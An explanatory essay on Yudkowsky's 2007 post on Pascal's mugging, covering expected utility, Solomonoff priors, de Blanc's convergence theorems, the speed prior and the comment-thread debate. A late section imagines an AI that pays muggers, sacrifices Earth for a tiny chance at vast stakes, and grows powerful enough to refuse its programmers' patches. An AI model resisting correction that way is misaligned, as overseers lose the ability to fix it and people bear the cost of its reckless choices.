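# Yudkowsky's 2007 post "Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities"

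## What the 2007 post says and the ideas it assumes

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, published it on 19 October 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, a short post on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that "simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people." The Matrix, from the 1999 film of that name, is a computer simulation that its inhabitants mistake for real life. The number 3^^^^3, written in a notation for very fast-growing operations, is a finite whole number with too many digits for anyone ever to write out.

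Yudkowsky, like almost everybody, would keep the five dollars, and he asks what could justify that. An agent that sets its probabilities by simplicity and picks the act with the best average result seems bound to pay, because the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is tiny, but not tiny enough to offset so many deaths. The name recalls Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet. The wiki entry *Pascal's Mugging* on LessWrong, which now hosts the post, defines the mugging as "a finite analogue of Pascal's wager."

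### Expected utility

The rule for choosing acts is to maximize expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The agent then chooses the act with the highest total.

A bet with a lower chance of winning can be the better bet if the prize grows by a larger factor than the chance shrinks. Suppose a raffle ticket costs $5 and has one chance in 100 of winning $300, and every dollar is worth the same to the buyer. The ticket brings in 0.01 × $300 = $3 on average, which is $2 less than its price. If the prize were $2,000 and the chance one in 200, the buyer would be half as likely to win, but the ticket would bring in 0.005 × $2,000 = $10 on average, which is $5 more than its price.

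The same sum works with lives. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill 1,000 people unless you pay, and you think there is one chance in a million that refusing will cost those lives. Refusal then costs a thousandth of a life on average, and you might reasonably keep your money. If the threat covers ten billion people and you leave the probability at one in a million, refusal costs 10,000 lives on average. Everything depends on whether the probability should fall as the number rises, and how fast. (The sum also counts ten deaths as exactly ten times as bad as one, with no ceiling, and assumes that refusing makes the deaths more likely than paying does. Critics have attacked both assumptions.)

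### Prior probability and program length

The choice of probabilities is therefore crucial. A prior probability is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before considering the evidence at hand. Evidence then raises or lowers that probability by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

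Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, start from two old maxims to explain where priors should come from. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Occam advised keeping only the simplest. A prior can respect both maxims by keeping every hypothesis and giving the simpler ones more weight. The Epicurean maxim matters a good deal here because an agent that keeps every hypothesis cannot dismiss the mugger's story by assigning it zero probability.

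The Occam half needs a measure of simplicity, and counting English words is not an adequate one. In an earlier post, *Occam's Razor* (2007), Yudkowsky compares two explanations of lightning, Maxwell's equations and "Thor was angry." He argues that Maxwell's equations are simpler, even though they take years of schooling to explain, because a computer program for them would be enormously easier to write than one for a god with a mind. "Thor was angry" is short in English only because speaker and listener both have brains that already contain the machinery of anger.

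Simplicity can therefore be measured by the length of programs. The reference computer is a Turing machine, an imaginary device with an endless tape and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time under fixed rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run the program of any other. The Kolmogorov complexity of a description is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a universal machine print it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of one thousand 9s with a random number of a thousand digits. The two are equally long when written out, but a one-line loop prints the 9s, while a program for the random number has to contain more or less all of its digits. Switching to a different universal machine changes such lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two machines, although a machine built to favor one particular string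 could make that amount large. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, credits the measure to three people working independently: Ray Solomonoff in 1964, Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966. Solomonoff was interested in induction, and the prior is named after him.

The Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis of complexity K a probability of about 2 to the power of minus K. Each extra bit halves it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at 2 to the minus 20, or one in 1,048,576, about one in a million. (The LessWrong wiki entry describes the prior as inversely proportional to the length of the description, which is a slip. Inverse proportion would put a 20-bit hypothesis near one in 20.)

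Each extra bit of program length halves the probability, rather than reducing it more gently, partly because there are infinitely many programs and their probabilities must not add up to more than 1. Bédard proves Kraft's inequality, the result that in any set of binary codewords where none is the beginning of another, the sum of 2 to the minus length is at most 1. For the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. If programs obey the same restriction, halving per bit keeps their total probability at or below 1.

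*Occam's Razor* gives the other part of the answer, which concerns hypotheses tailored to the data. Suppose a coin lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that someone rigged it to land in exactly that order fits the result 64 times better than the hypothesis of a fair coin. But a program for the rigged coin has to store the six results, which takes six bits, and each bit halves the hypothesis's prior probability, so the penalty is also a factor of 64 and cancels the gain. If the penalty per bit were smaller, the agent would eventually decide that all fair coins are rigged.

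Ordinary evidence routinely overcomes a prior probability of one in a million. In his follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to 1 lifts a 20-bit hypothesis to roughly even odds, and that anyone can get evidence that strong by flipping a coin 20 times. Whatever sequence comes up had a prior probability of one in 1,048,576, but a look at the record is enough to believe it.

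### The argument in order

Solomonoff induction makes predictions by weighting every program by its prior and by its fit to past data. Yudkowsky begins the 2007 post by observing that this method and a related one, Minimum Description Length, penalize a hypothesis for the length of its program but not for the time or memory the program would need to run. A few lines of code can describe a computation larger than the visible universe, and the prior penalizes them no more than any other program of the same length. Yudkowsky asks whether this leaves a mind open to finite versions of Pascal's wager, in which the stakes grow much faster than the complexity does.

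Yudkowsky shows that a simple program can compute a huge number. His example is 3^^^3, a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high. The stranger's threat then uses a number with one more arrow, 3^^^^3.

Yudkowsky next concedes to the skeptic that "magic powers from outside the Matrix" is a short phrase for a complicated state of affairs, as "Thor" was. For the hypothesis to be true, our world has to be a simulation, the world outside has to have room for arbitrarily large finite computations, and someone has to have inserted this particular stranger into our simulation and maintained a connection to an operator outside. A program for all that would be long, so the probability is exponentially smaller than the English phrase suggests, but this reduction is still far too small to offset 3^^^^3.

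Yudkowsky attributes the problem to the Solomonoff prior, which does not give a universe with vast stakes a correspondingly tiny probability. Even very slight evidence for such a universe, which is all the mugger supplies, is then enough to outweigh everything else in the decision. Some early readers took the puzzle to be about gullibility. A commenter named Andrew complained that Yudkowsky demanded a rigorous procedure for the probabilities while taking the utility from "what some dude says to you." Yudkowsky answered that the problem was the prior, not belief in the mugger, because a description of a universe has the same value whether or not anyone mentions it.

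After describing the threat, Yudkowsky discusses Pascal's wager, which he thinks fails because there are many possible gods. He then considers an AI built on some workable approximation of Solomonoff induction, which would have no human sense of the absurd to stop it from paying.

The thought of that AI leads Yudkowsky to question his own reaction. A mind running on Solomonoff induction would simply accept the answer, so he must be using some other standard when he calls it wrong, and he can't say what it is. He considers whether it might be an instinct against being exploited by arguments anybody could make, a dislike of any plan that loses in the most probable case, or a habit of ignoring very small probabilities altogether. He also asks whether the mistake might be his, and whether he should worry more about an improbable magical prankster than about the fate of humanity. He doesn't believe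 so, and writes that he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than hand over the money because it seemed rational.

Yudkowsky considers one repair, which is to penalize hypotheses for the time and memory their programs need. This would block the mugger, since simulating 3^^^^3 people takes an enormous amount of computing. But he calls it a hack and asks whether it is true. Simulating one human mind in rough outline takes exponentially less computing than simulating real quantum physics, so an agent with this penalty might conclude that the physical world is only a rough simulation run for its benefit. It might also conclude that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less memory. The objection has force because astronomy and physics have repeatedly shown the universe to be larger and harder to compute than people had thought, and a prior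 strict enough to stop the mugger would have counted heavily against those discoveries.

The post ends without an answer. Yudkowsky restates the problem as one for any mind that follows Occam's razor, and says he might have a solution if he could formalize whatever inner criterion was making him balk. He had discussed a variant with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006 but still had no resolution that satisfied him, so he opened the question to "any analytic philosophers who might happen to read Overcoming Bias."

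### The original wording and the retellings

Many people know the mugging from later versions, which changed some of the details. In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky explains the number 3^^^3, with three arrows, but the number in the threat is 3^^^^3, with four. Some later quotations drop the fourth arrow. The argument works with either number, though 3^^^^3 is vastly larger.

Yudkowsky himself made a bigger change. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he recalls his original mugger as a poorly dressed person in the street who claims to be a "Matrix Lord" and offers, just for fun, to save 3^^^^3 simulated people from death in return for five dollars. In the 2007 post, the stranger threatens to kill people rather than offering to save them, and the post neither describes his clothes nor uses the phrase "Matrix Lord".

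The switch from a threat to an offer hardly affects the arithmetic, since a death prevented counts the same as a life saved. It matters more for how people can reply. A threat suggests blackmail, and a commenter on the original post soon argued that a policy of heeding such threats would only encourage more of them. Replies based on deterrence fit the 2007 wording better than the 2013 wording, because an offer can be a swindle but involves no blackmailer to deter.

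Bostrom (2009) had already replaced the threat with an offer in *Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue in the philosophy journal *Analysis*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun proposes a deal to Blaise Pascal. Pascal first commits himself to a probability of one in 10 quadrillion that the man has magic powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 100 days, less the one given up, so Pascal hands over the wallet. The mugger's argument works because Pascal states his probability before he hears the size of the reward. Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with the name in a footnote, but the dialogue doesn't use Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that 1,000 quadrillion is far too small for the problem he had in mind, because he would gladly give longer odds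 than that against a random person being a Matrix Lord.

Yudkowsky took some of the blame for the confusion. He said he had meant the 2007 post to show that the standard way of assigning probabilities conflicts with the standard way of making decisions, but had not made clear that the conflict arises even without a mugger. If an agent adds up expected utility over every possible hypothesis, the sum may not converge.

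Yudkowsky was most annoyed that people had begun to apply "Pascal's mugging" to the feeling of being mugged that some of them got from any charitable appeal with very high stakes, whether or not anyone thought the probability was low. He wrote that this was "enough to make me regret having ever invented the term." He had made a similar complaint about Pascal's wager on 18 March 2009, in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, where he argued that the huge payoff is not what is wrong with Pascal's reasoning, and that a payoff is not improbable just because it is huge.

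Yudkowsky is right about the text of the 2007 post, since the tiny probability is half of its subtitle, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*. But his presentation made the drift easy. He never stated how small a probability has to be to count as tiny. The case is distinctive because its stakes outgrow a penalty for complexity, but he put that condition in technical sentences around a story that anyone could remember without them.

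## Why the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks

The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, is written in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for operations beyond exponentiation. Multiplication is repeated addition, and exponentiation is repeated multiplication. Knuth's arrows, typed as ^, extend this pattern, and each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation.

### From 27 to 3^^^^3

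With one arrow, 3^3 is ordinary exponentiation: 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

Two arrows stand for a tower of exponents, evaluated from the top down. 3^^3 is a tower of three threes, so it equals 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. A tower of four threes is 3 to the power of 7,625,597,484,987, which has about 3.6 trillion digits. A tower of five threes has so many digits that the number of digits is itself about 3.6 trillion digits long. Nobody could write out its value in full, because it has far more digits than the known universe has atoms (about 10^80).

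Three arrows repeat the tower-building. 3^^^3 equals 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, equals 3^^^(3^^^3). It can be reached through a sequence of exponent towers in which the value of each tower sets the height of the next. The first tower is a single 3. The second is a tower of three threes, which equals about 7.6 trillion, so the third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, which equals 3^^^3. The fourth is a tower of 3^^^3 threes. The mugger's number is the value of tower number 3^^^3 in this sequence.

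### A few characters of code

For all its size, 3^^^^3 contains very little information. A complete program for it takes five lines of the programming language Python:

```
def up(n, b):
    if n == 0: return 3 * b
    if b == 1: return 3
    return up(n - 1, up(n, b - 1))
print(up(4, 3))
```

The 4 in the last line is the number of arrows. The program is 116 characters long, or 928 bits at eight bits per character. No computer could finish running it, but its Solomonoff prior depends only on its length.

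A bigger threat hardly lengthens the program. Changing the number of arrows from 4 to 9 adds no characters. Changing it to a million adds six characters, or 48 bits, which divides the prior probability by about 280 trillion. But the change also multiplies the stake by far more than 3^^^^3.

Only numbers with short descriptions behave like this. If the mugger read out a long string of random digits, each digit would multiply the stake by ten, but it would also add 3.3 bits to the program and so divide the probability by ten, cancelling the increase.

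Gwern Branwen argues in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that if the probability an agent assigns to the mugger's promise shrinks more slowly than the promised reward grows, the mugger can respond to a refusal by raising the reward until the agent accepts.

### Multiplying by a Bible's worth of zeros

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky grants that "magic powers from outside the Matrix" is a complex hypothesis, but shows that this barely affects his argument. He takes a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying it by 3^^^^3, he writes, gives "pretty much 3^^^^3."

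An English Bible runs to roughly four million characters, so the fraction is about 10 to the minus 4 million. Each factor of ten corresponds to 3.32 bits, so a hypothesis with that prior probability would have a program of about 13.3 million bits, or 1.7 megabytes. This is about 14,000 times the length of the Python program above, which leaves a lot of room to describe the laws of an outside universe and the mind of its operator.

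The base-10 logarithm of a large number is roughly its count of digits, so multiplying the number by 10 to the minus 4 million subtracts 4 million from that count. The tower of four threes has 3.6 trillion digits and loses 4 million of them, about one in every 900,000. For the tower of five threes, the count of digits is itself 3.6 trillion digits long, and subtracting 4 million from it will normally change only the last seven or eight. The proportional change in the count is even smaller for 3^^^^3, which is an incomparably taller tower.

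"Pretty much" is fair only on this scale, because the product is smaller than 3^^^^3 by a factor of 10 to the 4 million. But it is still far larger than anything else in the agent's calculation, which is enough for the argument.

Several early commenters thought the probability could be even smaller. Andrew argued that anyone who can talk about 3^^^^3 can also talk about 1/3^^^^3. Yudkowsky replied that an agent has to calculate its probabilities and can't set them to whatever it likes. The calculation can't give a probability anywhere near as small as 1/3^^^^3, because the length of any program that produces the mugger's scenario, even a clumsy one, sets a minimum for the scenario's probability. If 1.7 megabytes of code are enough, the prior is at least 2 to the minus 13.3 million.

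Another commenter, Clough, suggested a probability on the order of 1/4^^^4. He said that in his experience threats lose credibility faster than they grow, and that he would ignore a man who threatened to kill a million people. Yudkowsky answered that Solomonoff induction could never produce a probability that small. He also objected to lowering a probability just because the consequences would be terrible. Early nuclear physicists had to work out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they couldn't skip the calculation by assuming that so many deaths must be improbable.

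The atmosphere example doesn't fully answer Clough's point, which was about people who make threats, not about physics. Liars can name any number, so a reasonable agent will trust extravagant threats less. But experience with human liars can lower a probability only by a limited amount. Yudkowsky replied "Nothing could possibly be that weak" when Nick Tarleton, another commenter, wondered whether the mugger's statement might be weak enough evidence to make the problem much less serious.

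### How large the stake has to be

A hypothesis of complexity K has a prior probability of about 2 to the minus K, so a stake of up to 2 to the K lives gives an expected loss of at most about one life. The table gives the complexity needed to reduce the expected loss to one life.

| Lives at stake | Complexity needed |
|---|---|
| 10^10 | 33 bits |
| 10^18 | 60 bits |
| 10^80 (atoms in the known universe) | 266 bits |
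| 10^100 (a googol) | 332 bits |
| 10^4,000,000 | 13.3 million bits |
| 10^(10^100) (a googolplex) | 3.3 × 10^100 bits |

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky compares an offer to save a googol lives with an offer to save a googolplex. A skeptic can dismiss the first because a full description of the mugger's home universe and state of mind would surely take more than 332 bits, or about 40 characters of text, which makes the offer's expected value tiny. Dismissing the second on the same grounds would require a description with more than a hundred billion billion bits for every atom in the observable universe, and nobody can seriously claim that the mugger's story is that complicated.

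This is why Yudkowsky says the stake needs at least two exponentiations. The penalty is also exponential, so the first exponentiation only matches it. For the stake to exceed the penalty, the exponent has to be larger than the length of any program that could describe the scenario. He concludes that ordinary hypotheses about the physical universe, which has only 10^80 atoms, shouldn't raise the problem.

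In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger tries a more ordinary bargain before he mentions magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep a promise at perhaps one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of Pascal's wallet. Pascal refuses because the wallet holds 10 livres and he doubts that the man even has 20,000, which makes the larger promise much less credible. The mugger then claims magical powers that would let him keep any finite promise. Pascal settles on a probability of one in 10 quadrillion only after this claim, and the mugger offers him 10^18 happy days.

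Pascal's probability corresponds to a complexity of about 53 bits, and the mugger's offer is large enough to outweigh any complexity under 60 bits. But 60 bits is only seven and a half characters of text, and no plausible program for an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension," as the mugger calls himself, could be that short. An agent with a Solomonoff prior would therefore refuse to hand over its wallet, so Yudkowsky's objection is correct about the number.

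In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives his probability for any promise, "however extravagantly generous," so the mugger could have offered a googolplex of days just as easily. Bostrom's version differs from Yudkowsky's in why the probability barely changes as the promise grows. In Bostrom's, Pascal concedes that it stays fixed, and a reader can refuse to make that concession. The philosopher Peter Baumann did so in the same volume of *Analysis*, calling a probability that ignores the size of the payout extremely implausible. In Yudkowsky's, the prior keeps the probability nearly fixed because a larger number takes so few extra bits to describe, and an agent committed to that prior has no concession to withdraw.

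### No mugger required

An agent with a Solomonoff prior has to add up its expected utility over every hypothesis, including those no stranger has ever mentioned. Yudkowsky later said he had failed to make this general difficulty clear.

Adding up predictions in this way gives a total of at most 1, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1 and the hypotheses' weights add up to no more than 1. Utilities have no such upper bound. If a list of hypotheses has probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the lives at stake are 3, 3^^2, 3^^3 and so on, the sum grows without limit. The first hypothesis contributes 1.5 lives, the second 6.75, the third about 953 billion, and the fourth a number with 3.6 trillion digits.

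Mixing gains with losses doesn't help either. One commenter on the 2007 post got a total of zero by pairing each gain with an equal loss, and infinity by counting the gains earlier than the losses. The hypotheses have no natural order, and the commenter asked "what order are you even supposed to count expected utility in?"

An agent in this position is worse off than one that pays the mugger. Its expected utility is undefined for paying, for refusing and even for unrelated actions such as eating breakfast, so it can't choose between them by maximizing expected utility.

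Two months after the post, Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a theorem of this kind. (He was one of the people with whom Yudkowsky had talked over the puzzle in 2006.) In his model, the environment is an unknown function. The agent puts in a whole number, which stands for an action, and gets back a whole number, which stands for what it observes. It has tried a finite set of inputs and is considering a new one. De Blanc assumes the following:

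- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the observations so far.
- Each of these has a positive probability, and some computable function gives a positive lower bound on it. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- Utility depends on the output and is unbounded. Its absolute value never falls below that of some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of any new input is then undefined. The expected utilities of a computable utility function therefore converge if and only if the function is bounded.

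De Blanc's proof uses a function, B, that outgrows even those written with up-arrows. If all programs are numbered, B(x) is the largest output that any program up to number x gives for the new input. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, and it exceeds any computable function at infinitely many values of x. De Blanc builds a hypothesis from each program that sets a new record for the largest output. The hypothesis matches all the observations so far, and for the new input it gives an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the record. Its probability can't fall below the computable lower bound, and B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. Infinitely many terms of the sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum can't converge.

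A steeper penalty for complexity would therefore not solve the agent's problem. Even if the nth hypothesis had a probability proportional to 1/3^^^n, the theorem would still apply, because 3^^^n is computable.

The assumption about which hypotheses to include is easy to overlook. In *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a LessWrong member tried to refute the theorem with a list of hypotheses in which hypothesis i has probability 3/4^i and never yields more than 2^i units of utility. Expected utility is then at most 3, even though utility has no upper limit. The attempt fails because de Blanc's agent has to give some probability to every computable function that fits the data. One commenter's example was the hypothesis that physics will break down for a single day in October 2011.

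Another commenter thought the result was easy to oversell, since the lower bound has to cover programs that may never halt. The theorem indeed doesn't apply to a prior that cuts a hypothesis's probability in proportion to its stake, as the leverage penalty does, because such a prior has no computable lower bound of the required kind.

A second paper, de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. He lists several ways to avoid the result, of which a bounded utility function may be the simplest. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses or have an uncomputable utility function. For instance, a utility function equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence of perceptions is unbounded, but its expected value is finite.

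De Blanc himself doubted the assumption that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. The mugger's victims would die where the agent can't see them, so the theorems don't strictly cover the case in the post, and Yudkowsky called de Blanc's work "similar-but-different."

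Later work on ideal agents of this type still uses bounded utilities, consistent with de Blanc's limit. AIXI, a mathematical model by Marcus Hutter, maximizes its expected reward under a universal prior much like Solomonoff's. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to other utility functions that are continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make little difference to the total. The paper requires continuity to guarantee that a best policy exists, but a continuous function on its space of histories is also bounded, so the expected utilities converge.

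### Charging for time and memory

The post considers assigning a lower probability to hypotheses whose programs need a lot of time or memory. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) had already proposed a detailed version of this idea, a "speed prior" that makes a universe less probable the more computing it takes to produce. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) defines the corresponding measure of complexity as the length of the program plus the logarithm of its running time. Each doubling of the running time then adds one bit, which amounts to dividing the probability by the number of steps.

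That is exactly enough to stop the mugger. Suppose that simulating a person takes at least one step. A program that simulates 3^^^^3 people then runs for at least 3^^^^3 steps, and dividing by the running time cancels the stake. All that remains is 2 to the minus the program's length, and by Kraft's inequality those terms add up to at most 1. Over all such hypotheses together, the expected number of victims is no more than one. (This works only if every unit of value takes computing time. Tarleton suggested that the mugger threaten 3^^^^3 units of disutility without saying what they consist of, and such units might be cheap to compute.)

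Yudkowsky asked whether the penalty is true, and Schmidhuber's paper shows how much it implies about physics. Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" with limited resources who computes all possible universes in the most efficient way, so observers should expect to find themselves in one that takes little computation. He infers that neutron decay looks random but follows a short, fast program, and that the universe has at most one chance in 2^n of lasting 2^n times as long as it already has. He admits that the first prediction goes against mainstream physics.

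Yudkowsky's own example was a painted sky in place of real galaxies. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), he defends the Solomonoff prior for not penalizing size. Once a program contains the laws that govern one galaxy, a billion more galaxies add no code. A program that makes a photon vanish once it has traveled too far for anyone to detect needs an extra law, so it is longer, and by this standard the painted sky is also the more complicated hypothesis.

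If a prior penalizes computation, whether it favors real galaxies over a painted backdrop depends on how much computation it takes to simulate physics. If the computation is proportional to the number of atoms, the prior probably still favors real galaxies. Earth has about 10^50 atoms and the known universe about 10^80, so replacing everything beyond Earth with a backdrop reduces the computation by a factor of 10^30, which the speed prior counts as 100 bits. That is about a dozen characters of code, and a program that switches from real physics to a convincing backdrop would almost certainly need more than a dozen extra characters. But quantum physics takes much more computation to simulate. On an ordinary computer, the known general methods take a time that grows exponentially with the number of particles, so each added particle adds a roughly fixed number of bits to the penalty. Replacing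 a single star with a backdrop would then save more bits than any backdrop program could use up, and an agent with this prior would have to bet that the sky is a backdrop.

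## Pascal's wager and whether opposite possibilities cancel out

Several of the first commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* thought they could ignore the threat without changing the prior. Refusing to pay the mugger might lead to 3^^^^3 deaths, but so might paying him, and perhaps the two possibilities cancel out. Philosophers have long made the same kind of reply to Pascal's wager.

### The wager and Professor God

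Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician, left the wager in unfinished notes. He thought reason can't settle whether God exists, so we should consider what we stand to gain or lose by believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pascal's Wager* sets out the argument as a table, where f1, f2 and f3 are any finite values.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
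| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

If p is the probability that God exists and f1 is the finite utility of wagering for God if he doesn't, then wagering for God has an expected utility of ∞ × p + f1 × (1 − p). This is infinite for any positive p, however small, while wagering against God has only a finite expected utility. An atheist can avoid the infinite expected utility by setting p to exactly zero, but a Solomonoff prior rules that out.

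The table includes only one god, and critics soon proposed others. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could argue the same way. The philosopher James Cargile showed in 1966 how easily anyone can invent more gods by suggesting that, for every real number x, there might be a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity.

To answer Pascal, the atheist needs a possible god who rewards unbelief, because if the rival gods all reward believers, the atheist still has no chance of an infinite prize. Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, notes that Leslie Stephen used such a god against Pascal in 1898, and that David Hume had earlier suggested that a god annoyed by human folly would favor philosophical skeptics. Yudkowsky's version is "Professor God," who lets only atheists into heaven. If Professor God is possible, belief and unbelief both have infinite expected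 utility. Yudkowsky says it is then easy to argue that they cancel, because infinities are "featureless and blank" and therefore all the same size.

### An imperfect mirror

One commenter, whom another addressed as GeniusNZ, denied that the possibility of many gods defeats even the original wager. Suppose you win a lottery ticket at one table by choosing 1 and get nothing by choosing 0. Other tables may offer tickets too, but you should still choose 1 at this one. GeniusNZ argued that the wager is threatened only by a god who wants the exact opposite and is exactly as probable, and that "any imperfection in the mirror" leaves a reason to wager.

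Amanda Askell makes the same point in *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012), where she imagines Saint Peter offering a choice of two doors. One is certain to lead to heaven, and the other gives a one-in-a-billion chance of heaven and otherwise leads to annihilation. Both doors have infinite expected utility, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if all infinite totals were equal, ignoring Pascal and eating a hamburger would be as good as believing, because a hamburger eater has some chance of ending up a believer. As a remedy, the philosopher George Schlesinger proposes choosing the more probable prize whenever the expected utilities are infinite. Under this rule, Professor God helps the atheist's case only if he is at least as probable as the gods who reward belief. Askell responds to the suggestion that God is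 just as likely to reward unbelief as belief by asking, "What could be the evidential basis for this perfect symmetry?"

GeniusNZ was right about this, and the post dismisses the original wager too quickly. The opposite possibilities cancel out only under a rule of arithmetic that makes every positive chance of an infinite prize equally good. Anyone who drops that rule has to compare how probable the different gods are.

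Duncan replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large finite number, H. He compares a god who saves only Christians, with probability pc, and a god who saves only skeptics, with probability ps. Christian belief then has the higher expected utility if pc − ps is greater than fa/H, where fa is a finite sum that covers the worldly gains and losses. Since H is so large, fa/H is practically zero, and even a tiny difference between pc and ps determines which option has the higher expected utility.

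The mugging has the same structure. Let a be the probability that 3^^^^3 people will die if you refuse but not if you pay, and let b be the probability of the reverse. Cases where paying doesn't affect whether they die make no difference to the choice. Paying then saves (a − b) × 3^^^^3 lives on average, at a cost of five dollars. You can ignore the threat only if a and b agree to roughly as many decimal places as 3^^^^3 has digits.

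Yudkowsky suspects that people miss this difficulty because they find infinity a comfortable idea. He writes that eternal life in heaven is much less intimidating than the thought of spending 3^^^^3 years on a fluffy cloud.

### An AI that does the sum

Most people would laugh at the mugger and act on the most likely explanation, which Yudkowsky says is that the mugger is "just a philosopher out for a fast buck." Yudkowsky then imagines an AI that calculates the probabilities, whereas a person would just call them small. Unless the probabilities cancelled exactly, the AI's choice would be "overwhelmingly dominated by whatever tiny differentials existed" between them.

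Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not question its code the way a human servant might wonder whether a master meant an absurd order, because "An AI *is* its code." If it is programmed to maximize expected utility under a Solomonoff prior, it has no separate common sense with which to reject a ridiculous result. A philosopher could try the mugging on it as a joke, and the AI might treat the whole Earth as trivial compared with a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives.

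An AI's programmers could add a rule against paying muggers. When a commenter named Konrad said that some hack was unavoidable, Yudkowsky agreed that something always has to be hard-coded, but he wanted code that made sense as a whole. He argued that a programmer who patches each problem as it comes up will eventually miss one, and by then the AI may be powerful enough to refuse the patch.

An AI of this kind would never look for reasons to doubt its answer, but Yudkowsky was already looking for them, so he had to ask by what standard he judged the answer wrong. If the opposite possibilities canceled exactly, the calculation would give the same answer as his instinct, and he would need no other standard. But he had noticed that he was inclined to rationalize, and a person might accept cancellation because it gives the desired answer.

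### The argument over QWERTYUIOP

Tom McCabe, one of the first to comment, asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. He pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP could conceivably cause vast suffering outside our simulation, if whoever runs it had programmed it that way, but that it might just as easily save lives. He types the letters anyway, because he knows of no reason why one result is more likely than the other.

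Andrew similarly objected that the mugger might kill everyone after taking the money, or spare them after a refusal, so the true stake might be minus 3^^^^3. He accused Yudkowsky of making up all the numbers and then forcing the difference between them to be positive. In a realistic case, such as a man with a bomb in a school, Andrew would ask the police whether handing over five dollars would make the man more or less likely to light the fuse, rather than assume it could only help.

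Andrew also thought he could pick a probability of 1/3^^^^3 as freely as Yudkowsky had picked 3^^^^3. But the mugger can use any number to describe a scenario, while the agent has to compute how likely that scenario is. In another reply in the thread, a commenter asked why Andrew shouldn't set the probability that he was God to one if people could choose their probabilities.

Nick Tarleton answered McCabe and Andrew together. He found it very implausible that a man saying "I will kill 3^^^^3 people unless X" is no evidence at all that he will do it. People's threats are connected to what they later do, even if only very weakly in this case.

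Another comment argued that typing QWERTYUIOP is equally likely to save or destroy the world because nobody has any evidence either way, whereas the mugger's words are slight evidence and make the opposite possibilities unequal. Yudkowsky disputed even the claim about typing. "Exactly the same?" he asked. "These are different scenarios." A program in which typing ten letters kills people differs from one in which it saves them, he argued, and an AI that computed the two probabilities would not adjust them to match.

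Someone then asked how a calculation that starts with no data could produce a difference. But the Solomonoff prior assigns each of these hypotheses a probability before any data arrive.

Yudkowsky replied to Andrew's point about the sign, "Let the differential be negative. Same problem." An agent that found a negative difference would keep its five dollars, but for an absurd reason. It would also sacrifice anything on Earth to make sure it never paid.

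Michael Vassar, who took McCabe's side, gave the most careful argument for exact cancellation. He said the reversed hypothesis is as complex as the original, so the two have equal priors. Because the mugger's claim has no connection with the facts, he argued, hearing it leaves them equally probable. A commenter called Utilitarian answered that the world contains too much evidence for opposed hypotheses to remain perfectly balanced. Utilitarian accepted that if a trustworthy AI had considered every objection, including the danger of encouraging more muggers, and still found a difference in favor of paying, people should follow its advice.

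Another commenter thought the possibilities balanced only because of how the example was set up. Suppose the same man has mugged you before over minor things, and he carried out his threat whenever you refused and held back whenever you paid. That history should make you at least slightly more inclined to believe him about the larger threat.

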